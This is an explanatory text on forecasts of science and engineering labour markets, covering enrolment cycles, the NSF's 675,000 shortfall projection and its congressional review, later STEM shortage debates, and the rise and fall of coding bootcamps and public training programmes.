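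In his figures, the number of first-year engineering students rose from about 30,000 in 1950 to 79,000 in 1957, fell to 65,000 in 1962, reached 80,000 in 1965, fell to 52,000 in 1973 and climbed to 115,000 in 1982. Changes in the number of young people cannot explain these swings, because the number of 18-year-old men was growing quickly while enrolment fell in the early 1970s. The alarm over Sputnik has no visible effect in the figures either. First-year enrolment fell by 11 per cent in 1958, when the first class after the launch entered, and Syverson's equations reproduce most of this fall without any term for Sputnik.

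In Freeman's model, a boom leads to a glut only if demand for graduates stalls, or at least grows more slowly, while the large classes are still in training. Syverson points out that if demand grows enough each year to absorb those classes, there need be no surplus and no dip in enrolment.

### Do students look ahead?

Freeman's results do not prove that students look only at present conditions, because a sensible student who tried to forecast the job market would also avoid a subject in which very large classes were about to graduate. Syverson compared Freeman's equations with those in a study of lawyers by Peter Pashigian, who assumed that law students predict their future earnings correctly on average. He found that the two models produce very similar equations for enrolment, even though they start from opposite assumptions about students.

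Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, tried to tell the two apart. The National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment* describes an earlier version of their model, which has four equations. In the first, pay depends on the total number of working engineers and on conditions that shift demand. In the second, the number of new students depends on the lifetime earnings they expect, prospects in other professions and the previous year's entry. The third tracks the number of engineers as people enter and leave, and the fourth describes how students form their expectations. Ryoo and Rosen used national survey data on pay and employment, enrolment counts and data on research spending. They tried versions in which students judge by future pay, past pay, both, or current pay alone. The last version produces the cobweb.

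They concluded that students look ahead. Enrolment was very sensitive to career prospects, and fewer students entered engineering when enough were already enrolled to crowd the market later. A profession that draws such students should have milder swings than the simple cobweb model predicts, because some people avoid a boom they expect to end. This is good evidence against the idea that students simply follow today's salaries, but it does not show that they forecast well. *Neglected Margins of Adjustment* notes that turning points are much harder to predict than trends. The data often reveal a turning point only years after it has happened.

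Petroleum engineering is a recent example of how little it can help to look ahead. Lynn, Salzman and Kuehn (2018), in *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets*, followed the American market after a large generation of engineers began to retire and the price of oil jumped. Average starting salaries, in 2014 dollars, rose from $73,711 in 2008 to $99,111 in 2013. The number of bachelor's degrees nearly doubled, from 521 in 2008 to 1,030 in 2011, too quickly for school-leavers responding to 2009 salaries to explain the increase. Some students must have transferred from other courses or responded to earlier pay rises. By 2015 the annual number of degrees was more than five times the 2003 figure.

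Then the oil price fell, and the share of new graduates who found jobs in oil and gas dropped from 95 per cent in 2014 to two-thirds in 2015. Consulting the official outlook would not have helped students. The Bureau of Labor Statistics predicted a decline in petroleum engineering jobs in every edition of its handbook from 2002 to 2008, and its 2014–15 edition predicted growth of 26 per cent over ten years, just before the slump.

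Professors at Texas A&M University warned that first-year enrolment across the country had jumped by 55 per cent in one year, from 1,388 in 2011 to 2,153 in 2012. Their department and the one at the University of Texas at Austin limited their growth. Freeman and Salzman (2018), in *Introduction to "U.S. Engineering in a Global Economy"*, report that this made little difference because other universities took the extra students. A department that limits its growth alone gives up students and fees but does little to prevent a glut.

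Employers can shorten the cycle by recruiting trained workers from abroad. According to the National Academies, the expansion of skilled visas in 1990 allowed American employers to increase the number of engineers within about a year, which makes cycles faster and changes in pay smaller. This recruitment can also reduce local workers' pay and their numbers in the occupation. In *Recruitment of Foreigners in the Market for Computer Scientists*, Bound, Braga and colleagues simulated a market in which firms could hire no more foreigners than they had in 1994. Under this simulated cap, computer scientists in 2004 earned 2.8 to 3.8 per cent more, and 7.0 to 13.6 per cent more Americans worked in the occupation.

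### When one budget pays for the students and the jobs

The oil companies drew students mainly with high salaries. A government that wants more scientists often pays for both the training and the jobs, as the American government did in physics.

The government supports more engineering and science jobs than its own payroll shows. Blank and Stigler's *Factors Influencing the Demand for Engineers and Chemists* (1957) found that only 9.4 per cent of American engineers and chemists worked in public administration in 1950. But private companies did much of the government's research under contract, work that had barely existed before 1940. By the 1980s the federal government was paying for about half of all American research and development. Syverson found that total spending on research and development could by itself account for 94 per cent of the variation in engineers' starting pay between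 1948 and 1972. That figure probably overstates the link, since any two things that rise together for most of a period will be closely correlated. Still, the timing of the downturn fits. The government cut its research spending in the mid-1960s, total spending fell in the early 1970s, and the number of first-year engineering students dropped by a third between 1968 and 1973.

New graduates are especially vulnerable to changes in public budgets because the number of openings depends mostly on how fast the budget is growing. If a government pays for 1,000 research posts and 30 people leave each year, there are 130 openings in a year when the budget grows by 10 per cent. If universities take this as normal and admit 130 people a year to five-year doctorates, 650 are in training at any time. If the budget then stays level, there are only 30 openings a year, or 150 over the five years in which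 those 650 people graduate. The other 500 don't get the posts they trained for, even though the government has cut nothing. A 3 per cent cut would leave no openings at all that year. This is roughly what happened in physics after the late 1960s, with much larger cuts.

A legislature can make such a change in one annual budget, and even students who look ahead can rarely see it coming. A student starting a doctorate in 1964 would have had to predict how much Congress would spend on research in 1970, which even members of Congress did not know.

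A surplus may also discourage new students less than it would in an ordinary cobweb, where falling pay keeps people away. *Neglected Margins of Adjustment* notes that university laboratories rely on doctoral students and postdocs, so more federal grants can increase demand for graduate students without increasing demand for people who have finished their doctorates. A laboratory with a new grant needs students this year, whatever their prospects in six years, and can offer them a stipend. Students may accept because they overestimate their own chances of success, even when they know that typical pay is low. In biology, more than 80 per cent of new PhDs went on to a postdoc, and these temporary posts let them put off finding a permanent job. A surplus can build up there for years before it appears in any count of unemployed scientists.

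## Why did the United States expect to lack 675,000 scientists, and what happened instead?

From 1986 the National Science Foundation (NSF) warned that American colleges would produce several hundred thousand too few scientists and engineers over the next two decades. The best-known figure, 675,000, came from Peter House, the head of the foundation's policy analysis division, and within a few years politicians, university presidents and newspapers were repeating it. By 1992 many young scientists could not find permanent jobs, and a congressional subcommittee was asking House where the number had come from. The subcommittee printed the drafts, memos and e-mails it collected, and this record of more than 1,300 pages gives an unusually full account of how officials made and used a manpower forecast. *Projecting Science and Engineering Personnel Requirements for the 1990s* (Marr, 2010) indexes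 the record document by document.

### How to arrive at 675,000

House started from the undisputed fact that the number of college-age Americans had peaked in the early 1980s and would fall through most of the 1990s. He then made two assumptions, which Mervis (1991) describes in *Congress Presses Probe Into NSF Prediction Of Scientist Shortage*. The first was that the share of young people who took a degree in natural science or engineering would stay between 4 and 5 per cent, as it had historically. The second was that the country would need as many of these graduates every year from then on as it had produced annually in 1984 to 1986, when the number was at a record high.

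If B is the record number of graduates, s is the fixed share and N is the number of people reaching graduation age in a given year, the gap for that year is

gap = B − sN

and the projected shortfall is the sum of the gaps. Suppose that 4 million people reach graduation age in the record year and 5 per cent of them take science or engineering degrees. That makes 200,000 graduates. If the age group then shrinks to 3.3 million and the share stays at 5 per cent, there are 165,000 graduates a year, or 35,000 fewer. Over 20 years the gaps add up to 700,000.

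The real figures were close to these invented ones. An NSF chart put science and engineering degrees at 208,000 in 1984. The projected shortfall of 675,000 over the 20 years to 2006 averages about 34,000 a year, or about a sixth of the 1984 figure.

The total depends heavily on its assumptions. If B is 180,000 instead of the record 200,000, the yearly gap drops to 15,000 and the total to 300,000. If the share rises from 5 to about 6 per cent, the gap disappears. The total also grows with every year added to the period, and Mervis found that House's papers varied the end date between 2000 and 2010.

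The calculation doesn't include employers' demand for graduates. In the example, employers might want 250,000 new graduates a year or 120,000, and the answer would still be 700,000. The foundation defined "shortfall" as the difference between a historical or expected value and an actual or adjusted one. By that definition, a bakery that sold 500 loaves on its best day has a shortfall of 100 whenever it bakes 400, even if 50 go unsold. House knew his method left out demand. He told an advisory panel in January 1991 that his staff had refused to estimate demand separately, or to split the total by field, because "the numbers were so weak".

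Colleagues had seen the problem much earlier. Marr's *Supplement to Projecting Science and Engineering Personnel Requirements for the 1990s* reproduces a November 1985 draft by Myles Boylan, later an analyst in House's division. Boylan agreed that the share of young people taking these degrees was remarkably stable. But he pointed out that outside engineering and computing, far more people had for decades graduated than found work in their subject. He thought supply in those other fields would be adequate even if the number of graduates fell considerably. He also put each year's new graduates at less than 8 per cent of working scientists and engineers. A sixth fewer graduates would therefore reduce the workforce by little more than 1 per cent a year, before counting people who changed jobs, postponed retirement or arrived from abroad.

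The assumption of a fixed share is easier to defend than the assumption about demand, since it had held for about 25 years. It was still risky for engineering, where Freeman and Syverson had found that first-year enrolment rises with starting pay. Supporters of the projection doubted this link. In January 1990, IEEE Spectrum reported the foundation's view that the market might not help, because higher starting salaries correlated only weakly with the number of degrees.

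### From fewer graduates to a shortage

Erich Bloch, the director of the NSF, used the calculation before House published it. In March 1986 he told a Senate committee that even if students kept choosing science at the 1983 rate, the country would produce "nearly 700,000 fewer baccalaureates in these fields" over twenty years. This described the arithmetic fairly, since he referred only to fewer graduates. House's division published the work in April 1987 as *The Science and Engineering Pipeline*, which projected a shortfall of 692,000 bachelor's degrees between 1985 and 2010, and sent it to more than 2,000 people. Later drafts put the shortfall at 675,000 by 2006.

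The figures changed as people copied them. The American Association of Engineering Societies traced one newspaper's number back to its origin in 1990, and Marr reproduces the result:

| Source | Claim |
|---|---|
| Working drafts by House's division, from 1988 | Shortfall of 540,000 graduates by 2000 and 675,000 by 2006 |
| Interim report of a task force set up by Congress, 1988 | Shortfall of as many as 560,000 professionals by 2010 |
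| *Chronicle of Higher Education*, 1989 | Shortfall of 560,000 scientists and engineers by 2000 |
| Women's College Coalition press release, 1989 | Net shortfall of about 750,000 by 2000 |
| *Frederick Post*, a Maryland newspaper, 1990 | Shortage of 750,000 by 2000 |

The newspaper's figure was 39 per cent higher than the foundation's figure for the same year. "Shortfall" had become "shortage", and "graduates" had become "scientists and engineers", although many people with science degrees never work in science. In the 1950s, people had similarly repeated the Soviet graduate ratio without its warnings.

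People used the forecast shortage to argue for more support for science education. In *Ominous Statistics Foretell Drastic Shortage Of Scientists*, Richard Atkinson, then president of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, cited a version of the forecast that put the shortage at nearly 400,000 by 2000. He recommended 3,000 new four-year fellowships for doctoral students and argued that leaving the matter to the market would be slow and ineffective. An engineering dean at Michigan State University calculated that making up a shortfall of 165,000 engineers would require five successive graduating classes to each be 50 per cent larger. Mervis reported that Congress cited a shortage of 675,000 by 2000 to justify higher spending in a 1990 law on science education.

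The foundation's budget was growing at the same time. President Reagan had proposed in 1987 to double it over five years, and President Bush endorsed the pledge. House and his deputy, Roger Shull, wrote in a 1991 book that the shortfall argument "helped to justify" Reagan's proposal and helped raise spending on school and college science and on research that would train more PhDs. They were proud of how famous the number had become, and wrote that most analysts thought the projection "inherently reasonable".

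### The 1992 hearing

Howard Wolpe, a Democratic congressman from Michigan, started an investigation in the summer of 1991 after statisticians and labour economists attacked the projection in the press. His subcommittee held its hearing on 8 April 1992.

One of its questions was who had checked the work. The foundation had given Wolpe the names of nine reviewers, seven of them outsiders. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, contacted all nine. According to *NSF Review* (Wells, 1992), eight said they had given no formal review, written or spoken, and the ninth could not remember. Of the eight, one had discussed the model with House's staff, three thought they might have had informal conversations, and four had received a copy and sent no comments. Officials told the GAO that by "review" they had meant "professional interaction".

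The foundation had also listed the participants in a 1986 workshop as reviewers, but the analyst who organised the workshop said nobody there had reviewed or discussed the study. The foundation had told Wolpe that an expert panel at the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, had approved House's contributions. The director of that office's project said its panels did not approve such things.

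Wells did find that the study had gone through the normal internal procedures. The foundation's director of public affairs had refused to release it as an NSF report because he thought such a policy document was unusual and perhaps unprecedented. House's division instead issued it under its own name, with a disclaimer that it was not official policy. Readers had little reason to notice the difference, since the foundation's director was using the same figures in Congress.

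*Study Predicting Shortage of Engineers Called Flawed* (West, 1992) reports that House told the subcommittee he had described a hypothetical situation and had never meant to forecast supply and demand. The calculation is consistent with that account, but his book undercuts it, and under questioning he conceded that he had boasted in the book about how widely people accepted the study's assumptions. Walter Massey, who had succeeded Bloch, said that others had used the projection "well beyond its limited utility".

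### Forecasters with something to gain

Wolpe thought the mistake came partly from Bloch's wish for a larger education budget. Bloch had been seeking a presidential promise to double the foundation's budget when House began the analysis in 1985. According to Mervis, House did so at Bloch's request. Allan Bromley, the president's science adviser, doubted that the shortage was as large as the foundation had suggested. When asked whether the claimed shortage had helped build support for the budget, he answered, "Yes, definitely", and said that a smart administrator uses whatever is at hand.

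Raymond Bye, the foundation's chief lobbyist, denied that anyone had tied the number to a request for money. He told Mervis he did not think the foundation had ever cited a particular number in testimony to Congress, but Bloch's 1986 statement contradicts this. Bye admitted that the foundation had never issued a press release disowning the figure when someone quoted it in public, and that the number "probably was useful" in the budget debate.

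The evidence does not show that House or Bloch invented a shortage. Wells traces the work to a 1984 request from the White House science office, and the number of young people really was falling. Bloch had other reasons to worry, such as the growing share of doctorates going to foreign students. But a large projected shortfall helped the foundation, so its leaders probably had little reason to ask for the missing estimate of jobs, which might have made the shortfall smaller.

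Some of the best criticism came from the foundation's own statisticians, who worked in a separate division. Two of them, Joel Barries and Mary Golladay, criticized a 1989 draft, but House rejected their objections. In February 1991 Golladay warned that it was dangerous for the same group to make projections and use them to argue for policies. She also feared that weak forecasts could hurt the mathematics and science programmes linked to them, which she thought were clearly needed.

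The critics also had a stake in the debate. Several letters in the hearing record came from engineers' associations and from a trade union body for professionals, whose members tend to earn more when fewer people enter their occupations. Kevin Aylesworth, a physicist who testified, had founded a network for young scientists struggling to find work. But the critics' complaints were easier to check than House's projection because they concerned jobs people were applying for at the time.

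### The job market for scientists in the early 1990s

West reports that the expert witnesses said the shortage, which was supposed to begin in the late 1980s, "has never materialized". They added that many fields had a surplus.

Physics has the most detailed figures. *The Physics Job Market* (Kirby and Czujko, 1993) counted about 800 physics openings for people with doctorates in 1992: 440 in universities and colleges, 180 in national laboratories and, by a rough estimate, 175 in industry. At least 1,150 new graduates entered the American job market that year. They competed with more than 2,200 postdocs, with senior physicists whom companies such as IBM were laying off, and with experienced researchers from the former Soviet Union. The gap had widened by 1994. *Job Market Grows Bleaker* (APS News, 1995) reported a lecture in which Czujko put that year's new doctorates at 1,450 and openings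 at about 750.

Jobs were also scarce in other subjects. In September 1991 about 12 per cent of new mathematics PhDs were still looking for work, more than twice the share a year earlier, and unemployment among new chemistry PhDs reached 11 per cent, according to Physics Today's *Signs of Tighter Job Market Grow; More Than Recession at Work* (1992). Amherst College received 800 applications after one open-ended advertisement for a physicist. In biology, *The Ph.D. Glut* (Dye, 1995) described a molecular biologist who had spent nearly three years as a postdoc at a prestigious university in California and saw little hope of a permanent job.

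Unemployment across the profession stayed low. In spring 1992 only 1.6 per cent of physicists with doctorates were out of work, about the same as for doctorate holders in general. New graduates had more difficulty, much of which does not appear in unemployment figures. Around the time they graduated, 12 per cent of the 1993 class of physics PhDs were unemployed, and about 20 per cent were either unemployed, working part-time or in jobs well below their qualifications. The share of new PhDs who took postdocs had risen from 40 per cent in the early 1980s to about two-thirds.

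These figures mostly concern people with doctorates, while the projected shortfall of 675,000 was in bachelor's degrees. The evidence on bachelor's graduates is more limited, but in physics it shows a similar pattern. Ten per cent of 1990 physics bachelor's graduates said they were unemployed the following winter, up from 7 per cent a year earlier.

Many graduate students told Kirby and Czujko that the predictions had misled them. They described the predictions correctly, but the projection can hardly have caused the 1992 surplus in physics. Someone who finished that year after five to seven years of study had started between 1985 and 1987, before the number was famous. Annual physics doctorates had grown by 45 per cent in a decade, almost entirely because of foreign students, whom House's calculation left out, while American citizens went on earning about 700 a year. The projection more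 likely did harm by keeping people in training while the job market got worse, and by supporting larger research budgets, which gave laboratories money to take on students. Once the bad news spread, the number of first-year graduate students in physics fell by about 20 per cent in three years, but this would not reduce the number of new doctorates for about another five years.

The *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group on the Supply of Science* (1993) records a federal committee's disagreement about the future job market for scientists. Most members leaned towards the view that demand would recover once the recession and the defence cuts ended. Others thought that growing foreign competition had changed the market permanently, and that the government should pay for less training until the outlook was clearer. The group advised against cutting graduate programmes, partly because federal fellowships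 and traineeships were the main support of only 6 per cent of graduate students in these subjects, so cutting them would do little to reduce the number of students. It recommended broader degrees that give graduates a wider choice of jobs, and retraining for people whose fields had shrunk.

### What the National Research Council concluded

In 1991 Teitelbaum offered to tell the NSF's advisers how well earlier projections had performed. In the late 1990s the NSF and the Sloan Foundation, a charity where he worked, paid the National Research Council to examine how people forecast the market for scientists. The Council concluded in *Forecasting Demand and Supply of Doctoral Scientists and Engineers* (2000) that since the 1950s "accurate forecasts have not been produced".

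The committee gave two explanations for the failed forecasts of the late 1980s. The forecasters did not foresee the recession, the end of the Cold War or the law that abolished compulsory retirement, which kept older professors in their posts. Their models also left out how a labour market adjusts, such as through changes in pay, immigration and people moving between fields. Johnson, who wrote a paper for the workshop, counted at least ten outside variables that affect jobs and pay in a profession. Forecasters can predict two or three of them, mainly the age structure of the population, twenty years or more ahead. House had based his projection on one of these predictable variables.

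The unexpected events are a better excuse for the forecasts of PhD jobs than for the predicted shortage of 675,000 scientists. Without a recession there would have been more jobs in 1992, but the 675,000 figure would still not have measured how many.

The committee found some use for what it called gap models, which project supply and demand separately and compare them. Such a model shows how much pay, immigration and other factors would have to change supply or demand to close the gap, and economists who assume that markets adjust quickly often fail to show that they do. Readers go wrong when they take the gap for a prediction. People also move between fields much more than a simple model allows. Of Americans with a bachelor's degree in computer science, 53.5 per cent took jobs outside the field, and only a third of people in computer science jobs had a degree in the subject. Leaving out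 pay can also mislead in the other direction, as in a 1995 model by Massy and Goldman that omitted it and forecast a considerable oversupply of PhDs in most fields.

The National Academies' *Summary and Recommendations* advised the NSF not to produce or sponsor "official" forecasts. The committee said the foundation should instead collect data, publish them quickly and use forecasts from independent bodies, because people could see a connection between its projections of shortages and its funding. The committee thought students needed a general picture of their likely careers and chances of success, and above all of the job market a few years ahead, when they would be looking for work. Other organisations could still make forecasts, and several with a stake in the results soon did.

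### The argument since 2005

In July 2005 the *National Journal* asked in a headline whether America faced "A New Sputnik Moment". That October a committee of the National Academies argued in *Rising Above the Gathering Storm* that the country was losing its lead in science. The committee recommended 25,000 new undergraduate scholarships and 5,000 new graduate fellowships a year, better teacher training, and more money for basic research. It justified these proposals mainly by the social goal of staying ahead of other countries, and offered little evidence that employers had jobs they could not fill.

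It also repeated the claim that China had produced more than 600,000 engineers in 2004, India 350,000 and the United States about 70,000. Researchers at Duke University checked these numbers in December 2005 and found that the Chinese and Indian figures included two- and three-year diplomas. When they counted only bachelor's degrees and included computing and information technology for every country, they got about 352,000 for China, 137,000 for the United States and 112,000 for India.

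Congress responded with the America COMPETES Act, which President George W. Bush signed in August 2007. The act authorised $33.6 billion for science, engineering and mathematics programmes over three fiscal years (Matthews, 2008, *Science, Engineering, and Mathematics Education*). As in 1958, the actual funding depended on later budgets.

Lindsay Lowell, a demographer at Georgetown University, and Harold Salzman replied that year in *Into the Eye of the Storm*. They calculated that between 1985 and 2000 about 435,000 American citizens and permanent residents a year earned degrees in science and engineering, while the number of jobs in those fields grew by about 150,000 a year. Unlike House, they counted jobs, but their comparison exaggerates the surplus because it leaves out posts that came open when people retired and includes graduates earning a second or third degree. Many other graduates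 chose careers outside science and engineering, and employers in finance or medicine may have wanted them for their scientific training.

The strongest argument for the other side is that employers throughout the economy want the skills of scientists and engineers, so a count of science jobs understates demand. Carnevale and his colleagues at Georgetown have long argued this. In 2012 *Engage to Excel*, a report by President Obama's council of science advisers, drew on similar projections and said that the country would need about a million more STEM graduates over a decade than it was on course to produce. This calculation was better than House's because it included an estimate of demand. But the estimate depended on how many jobs the council counted as needing a STEM degree, and the report, like House, gave one total for very different subjects.

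Yi Xue and Richard Larson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to settle the dispute in 2015 in *STEM Crisis or STEM Surplus? Yes and Yes*. They examined the market by subject, level of degree and type of employer, using published statistics and interviews with recruiters. Universities had more PhDs than permanent posts in most subjects. The government was short of people in some specialities, such as nuclear engineering and cybersecurity, partly because many of its jobs are open only to citizens. Companies wanted software developers, data scientists and petroleum engineers, but had plenty of chemists, physicists and biomedical PhDs to choose from. So employers and disappointed graduates could both be right about their own part of the market.

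This answer is the most convincing in the debate, but it goes out of date quickly. Xue and Larson listed petroleum engineering as a shortage field in 2015, just as the oil price slump hit its new graduates.

Unemployment among recent graduates still varied widely by subject in 2023. Survey data from that year, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in February 2025, put the rate at 1.0 per cent for civil engineers and 1.4 per cent for aerospace engineers, but 6.1 per cent for chemists and 7.8 per cent for physicists. Computer science, which many politicians had promoted as the safe choice, was also at 6.1 per cent. These rates are only a rough guide because they cover small groups in a single year, and they don't measure job quality.

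The federal budget is also still as hard to predict as it was in the 1960s. In April 2025 the NSF offered 1,000 graduate research fellowships, about half the usual number, and added 500 in June. The White House then asked Congress to cut the foundation's 2026 budget by more than half. Congress refused in January 2026 and kept the cut to a few per cent.

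## Why did governments and students bet on coding, and how did it turn out?

After the recession of 2007 to 2009, programming looked like the safest skill a young American could learn. Software companies paid well and were hiring while much of the economy was not. For the next fifteen years, large numbers of students chose computer science degrees. *Congrats, new grads! Welcome to job market hell* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) describes the implicit promise behind that choice: "Learn to code, and you're set for life." Adults who could not spend four years at university took bootcamps, and several governments paid for programming courses in schools and for the unemployed.

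In March 2015 President Obama launched TechHire, a programme to move people quickly into technology jobs. The White House's *FACT SHEET* on the launch counted about five million open jobs in the United States, more than half a million of them in information technology. It said jobs needing IT skills paid on average 50 per cent more than the private-sector average. Cities and states would train people in "months, not years", through community colleges, online courses and coding bootcamps. The federal government offered $100 million in grants, mainly for people who find it hard to train, such as parents without childcare and people with limited English. Fees that employers pay to hire skilled foreigners on H-1B visas funded the grants.

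Obama followed this in January 2016 with Computer Science for All, which was meant to give every pupil the chance to learn the subject. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2016) cited more than 600,000 open technology jobs and a projection that 51 per cent of STEM jobs would be in computing by 2018.

In both cases "shortage" meant unfilled jobs, but a count of open jobs is weak evidence that employers lack qualified applicants. Suppose employers fill two million IT posts a year, including posts filled by people changing jobs, and each takes three months to fill. About 500,000 posts will be open at any moment, even if every one attracts a qualified applicant. The salary figure was not evidence of a shortage either, because it gave the level of pay and not its growth. In December 2016 another White House *Fact Sheet* (2016) put the number of open technology jobs at half a million and projected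 that it would more than double within four years. January's figure for the previous year had been higher than half a million.

### Computing in schools

The Obama administration asked Congress for $4 billion for states and $100 million for school districts. Congress had not provided the money by December 2016, according to a Verge report cited by Jobs & Hire (2016), and Obama left office a month later. That left about $135 million over five years from the existing budgets of the National Science Foundation and the agency that runs AmeriCorps, a national volunteer programme. States, cities and charities therefore became responsible for most of the expansion in American schools.

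England had gone further in September 2014, when it replaced a school subject largely about using office software with computing, in which children write simple programs from the age of five. The reform proved hard to staff. Three years later the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, found that more than half of English schools did not offer computer science as an exam subject at sixteen.

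Jobs were only part of the case for teaching children to program. The White House's *Computer Science For All* (2016) also argued that pupils should be able to create technology as well as use it, and that citizens need some understanding of how it works. Job vacancy figures could not prove or disprove either argument. A ten-year-old who started programming in 2016 would not leave university until about 2028, so job vacancies in 2015 were nearly irrelevant to that child's prospects.

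### How a bootcamp works

The first American coding bootcamps opened in 2011 and 2012. Liz Eggleston, co-founder of the bootcamp listing and review site Course Report, has surveyed the schools since 2014. In Eggleston and Jones (2014), *2014 Programming Bootcamp Survey*, the average course lasted 10.4 weeks and cost $9,900. In Eggleston (2020), *2020 Coding Bootcamp Market Size Study*, the averages had risen to 17.3 weeks and $14,142. Students typically spend at least 40 hours a week in class or writing programs. About nine in ten learned to build complete websites, including both the pages visitors see and the server software behind them.

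The courses were so short that schools could quickly change what they taught. In 2017 JavaScript overtook Ruby on Rails as the most common teaching language and was used in 39 per cent of web development courses, according to Campus Technology's *Study* (2017). A year later its share was 51 per cent.

Most students paid up front, in instalments or with a loan. Some schools offered an income-share agreement, under which the student paid nothing at first and later gave the school a percentage of their salary. Lambda School, an online bootcamp founded in 2017, typically took 17 per cent of a graduate's pay for 24 months once the graduate earned at least $50,000 a year, up to a total of $30,000. Someone who found a job at $60,000 would pay $10,200 a year, or $20,400 in total, and someone who never earned $50,000 would pay nothing.

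These agreements are appealing because the school takes on some of the risk, but they also make its income depend on the job market. If 80 per cent of Lambda's students found jobs at $60,000, it would collect an average of $16,320 per student. If only 40 per cent did, it would collect $8,160 for the same teaching, and the money would arrive up to two years late. Eggleston counted 12 schools offering these agreements in 2018 and 23 in 2020. By 2024 few bootcamps still offered them. The share had fallen from 23 to 5 per cent in about two years, according to Career Karma (2024), a company that matches students with bootcamps.

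### The closures of 2017 and the second boom

The number of coding boot camp graduates rose almost sevenfold, from 2,178 in 2013 to 15,077 in 2016. In July 2017, two of the best-known schools, Dev Bootcamp and The Iron Yard, announced within a week of each other that they would close. Reuters' *Some Coding Boot Camps Stumble in a Crowded Field* (2017) counted at least eight closures that year. Nearly 100 schools were competing, more than twice as many as three years earlier. Dev Bootcamp's enrolment was still growing, but the company said it could not find a business model that covered the daily cost of its campuses.

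The schools did not foresee the slowdown. Each year Eggleston asked them how many students they expected to graduate, and the next year she asked how many had graduated. The figures below come from Eggleston (2018), *2018 Coding Bootcamp Market Size Study*, and the 2014 and 2020 surveys.

| Year | Schools' forecast | Actual graduates | Error in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 5,987 | 6,740 | 11 per cent too low |
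| 2017 | 22,949 | 16,164 | 42 per cent too high |
| 2018 | 20,316 | 15,429 | 32 per cent too high |
| 2019 | 23,043 | 18,027 | 28 per cent too high |

The people enrolling the students made these forecasts for the same calendar year. Eggleston thinks part of the error for 2017 came from schools moving staff into training for companies. The forecast also spread before anyone could check it. The 2017 headline that bootcamps produced one graduate for every 3.5 from university computer science courses was based on it, but the actual ratio was about one to five.

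The pandemic started a second boom. In Eggleston's 2020 survey, 47 per cent of schools reported more demand for their courses, and 59 per cent said fewer graduates were finding jobs. This is the reverse of the cobweb cycle, in which students avoid a field when jobs are scarce. People who had lost work had time to retrain, and courses that had moved online were easier to join. Technology companies then went on a hiring spree, which peaked in 2022. Career Karma counted 56,917 graduates in 2021 and 58,756 in 2022. Its numbers are much higher than Eggleston's because it counts LinkedIn profiles from a longer list of schools, including university-branded courses, so the two series cannot be combined.

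Well-known schools began to close again in 2023, including Kenzie Academy and Codeup. Rithm School, Momentum and Code Fellows followed by the end of 2024. In December 2024 the education company 2U, whose bootcamps for more than 50 universities had produced over 96,000 graduates, said it would replace the bootcamps with shorter certificates (Drozdowski, 2025, *The Rise and Fall(?) of Coding Bootcamps*).

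Career Karma nevertheless found 12 per cent more graduates in 2023 than in 2022 and projected a further rise for 2024. Some of the fastest-growing schools on its list do much of their teaching outside the United States, such as Moringa School in Kenya and Holberton, which had expanded into Azerbaijan and France. Career Karma also makes its money from people who choose bootcamps. The closures are better evidence about the American market, though they do not show how many students went to the surviving schools.

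### What the schools claimed about jobs

In August 2017 Reuters reported that the Flatiron School in New York advertised a job placement rate of 97 per cent and an average starting salary of almost $76,000, and that an accounting firm audited its results. Two months later the school paid $375,000 to settle a case brought by New York's attorney general, partly over an earlier claim of 98.5 per cent. That figure included apprentices, contractors and freelancers, some of whom had worked for less than twelve weeks. The average salary covered only graduates with full-time jobs, who were 58 per cent of classroom graduates and 39 per cent of online graduates.

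Even an audited figure like that can mislead applicants, because it depends on whom the school counts. Suppose 100 people start a course and 75 finish. The school leaves out 15 graduates who have stopped answering its e-mails or are not looking for work. Of the remaining 60, 54 are earning something, so the placement rate is 90 per cent. If 14 of the 54 are freelancing or working for the bootcamp itself, only 40 of the original 100 have the kind of job they signed up for. Career Karma lists several bootcamps, including Springboard and Le Wagon, among the largest employers of bootcamp graduates, probably because they hire their own graduates as instructors.

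Lambda School's case was more serious. The school renamed itself the Bloom Institute of Technology, or BloomTech, and in April 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator of lending, permanently banned it from consumer lending. The bureau found that the school had advertised placement rates of 71 to 86 per cent when its internal figures were closer to 50 per cent, and as low as 30 per cent for some groups of students. It also found that BloomTech had told students that its income-share agreements were not loans, although they carried an average finance charge of about $4,000. The school said it earned nothing until its students did, but it sold many of the agreements to investors before those students had jobs.

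Ten bootcamps promised at the TechHire launch to publish yearly results in a shared format that a third party would validate. Some schools later did so, but publishing was voluntary, and a school with poor results had good reason not to take part.

Tests of graduates by Triplebyte, a company that screened programmers for technology firms, were more encouraging. It found bootcamp graduates about as good as university graduates at practical programming, but weaker in algorithms and in understanding how computers work at a low level. In *Can ‘Coding Bootcamps’ Fix The Shortage of Engineers?*, Kokalitcheva (2016) summarized the company's answer to that question as "yes, kind of". But these graduates had applied for jobs through Triplebyte, so they were probably better than the average bootcamp student.

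### What happened to people on public programmes

Governments that paid for training had more reason than the schools to measure it carefully. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the TechHire and Strengthening Working Families Initiative Grant Programs* (2023) describes a trial of TechHire and a sister programme for parents, which randomly assigned 952 applicants at five sites to training or a control group. After two years, more of the trainees had completed a course, and 46 per cent of them worked in a job related to their training, against 37 per cent of the control group. But the trainees were no more likely to be employed and earned no more.

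A year later the result was the same. *Three-Year Impacts of the TechHire and Strengthening Working Families Initiative Grant Programs* (Vermette, Schaberg and Gasper, 2025) reports that about 76 per cent of the trainees and 80 per cent of the control group had worked at some point in the third year, and that both groups earned around $22,000. Only the long-term unemployed had seemed to gain after two years, when 67 per cent of those in the programme had worked in the second year, against 51 per cent of those without it. The courses covered several high-technology industries besides software and took people who faced more obstacles than the typical bootcamp student, so the trial is better evidence about TechHire than about coding courses in general.

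England copied the American model in 2020 with Skills Bootcamps, publicly funded courses for adults that last up to 16 weeks and end with a job interview. They cover trades such as welding and lorry driving as well as programming. The government budgeted about £500 million for the first five years and paid providers partly by results. According to *£500m skills bootcamps failing to boost job prospects* in FE Week, a newspaper for English colleges, a provider received 40 per cent of its fee for each learner at the start, 30 per cent when the learner had an interview, and 30 per cent for a positive outcome such as a new job or more responsibility in an existing one.

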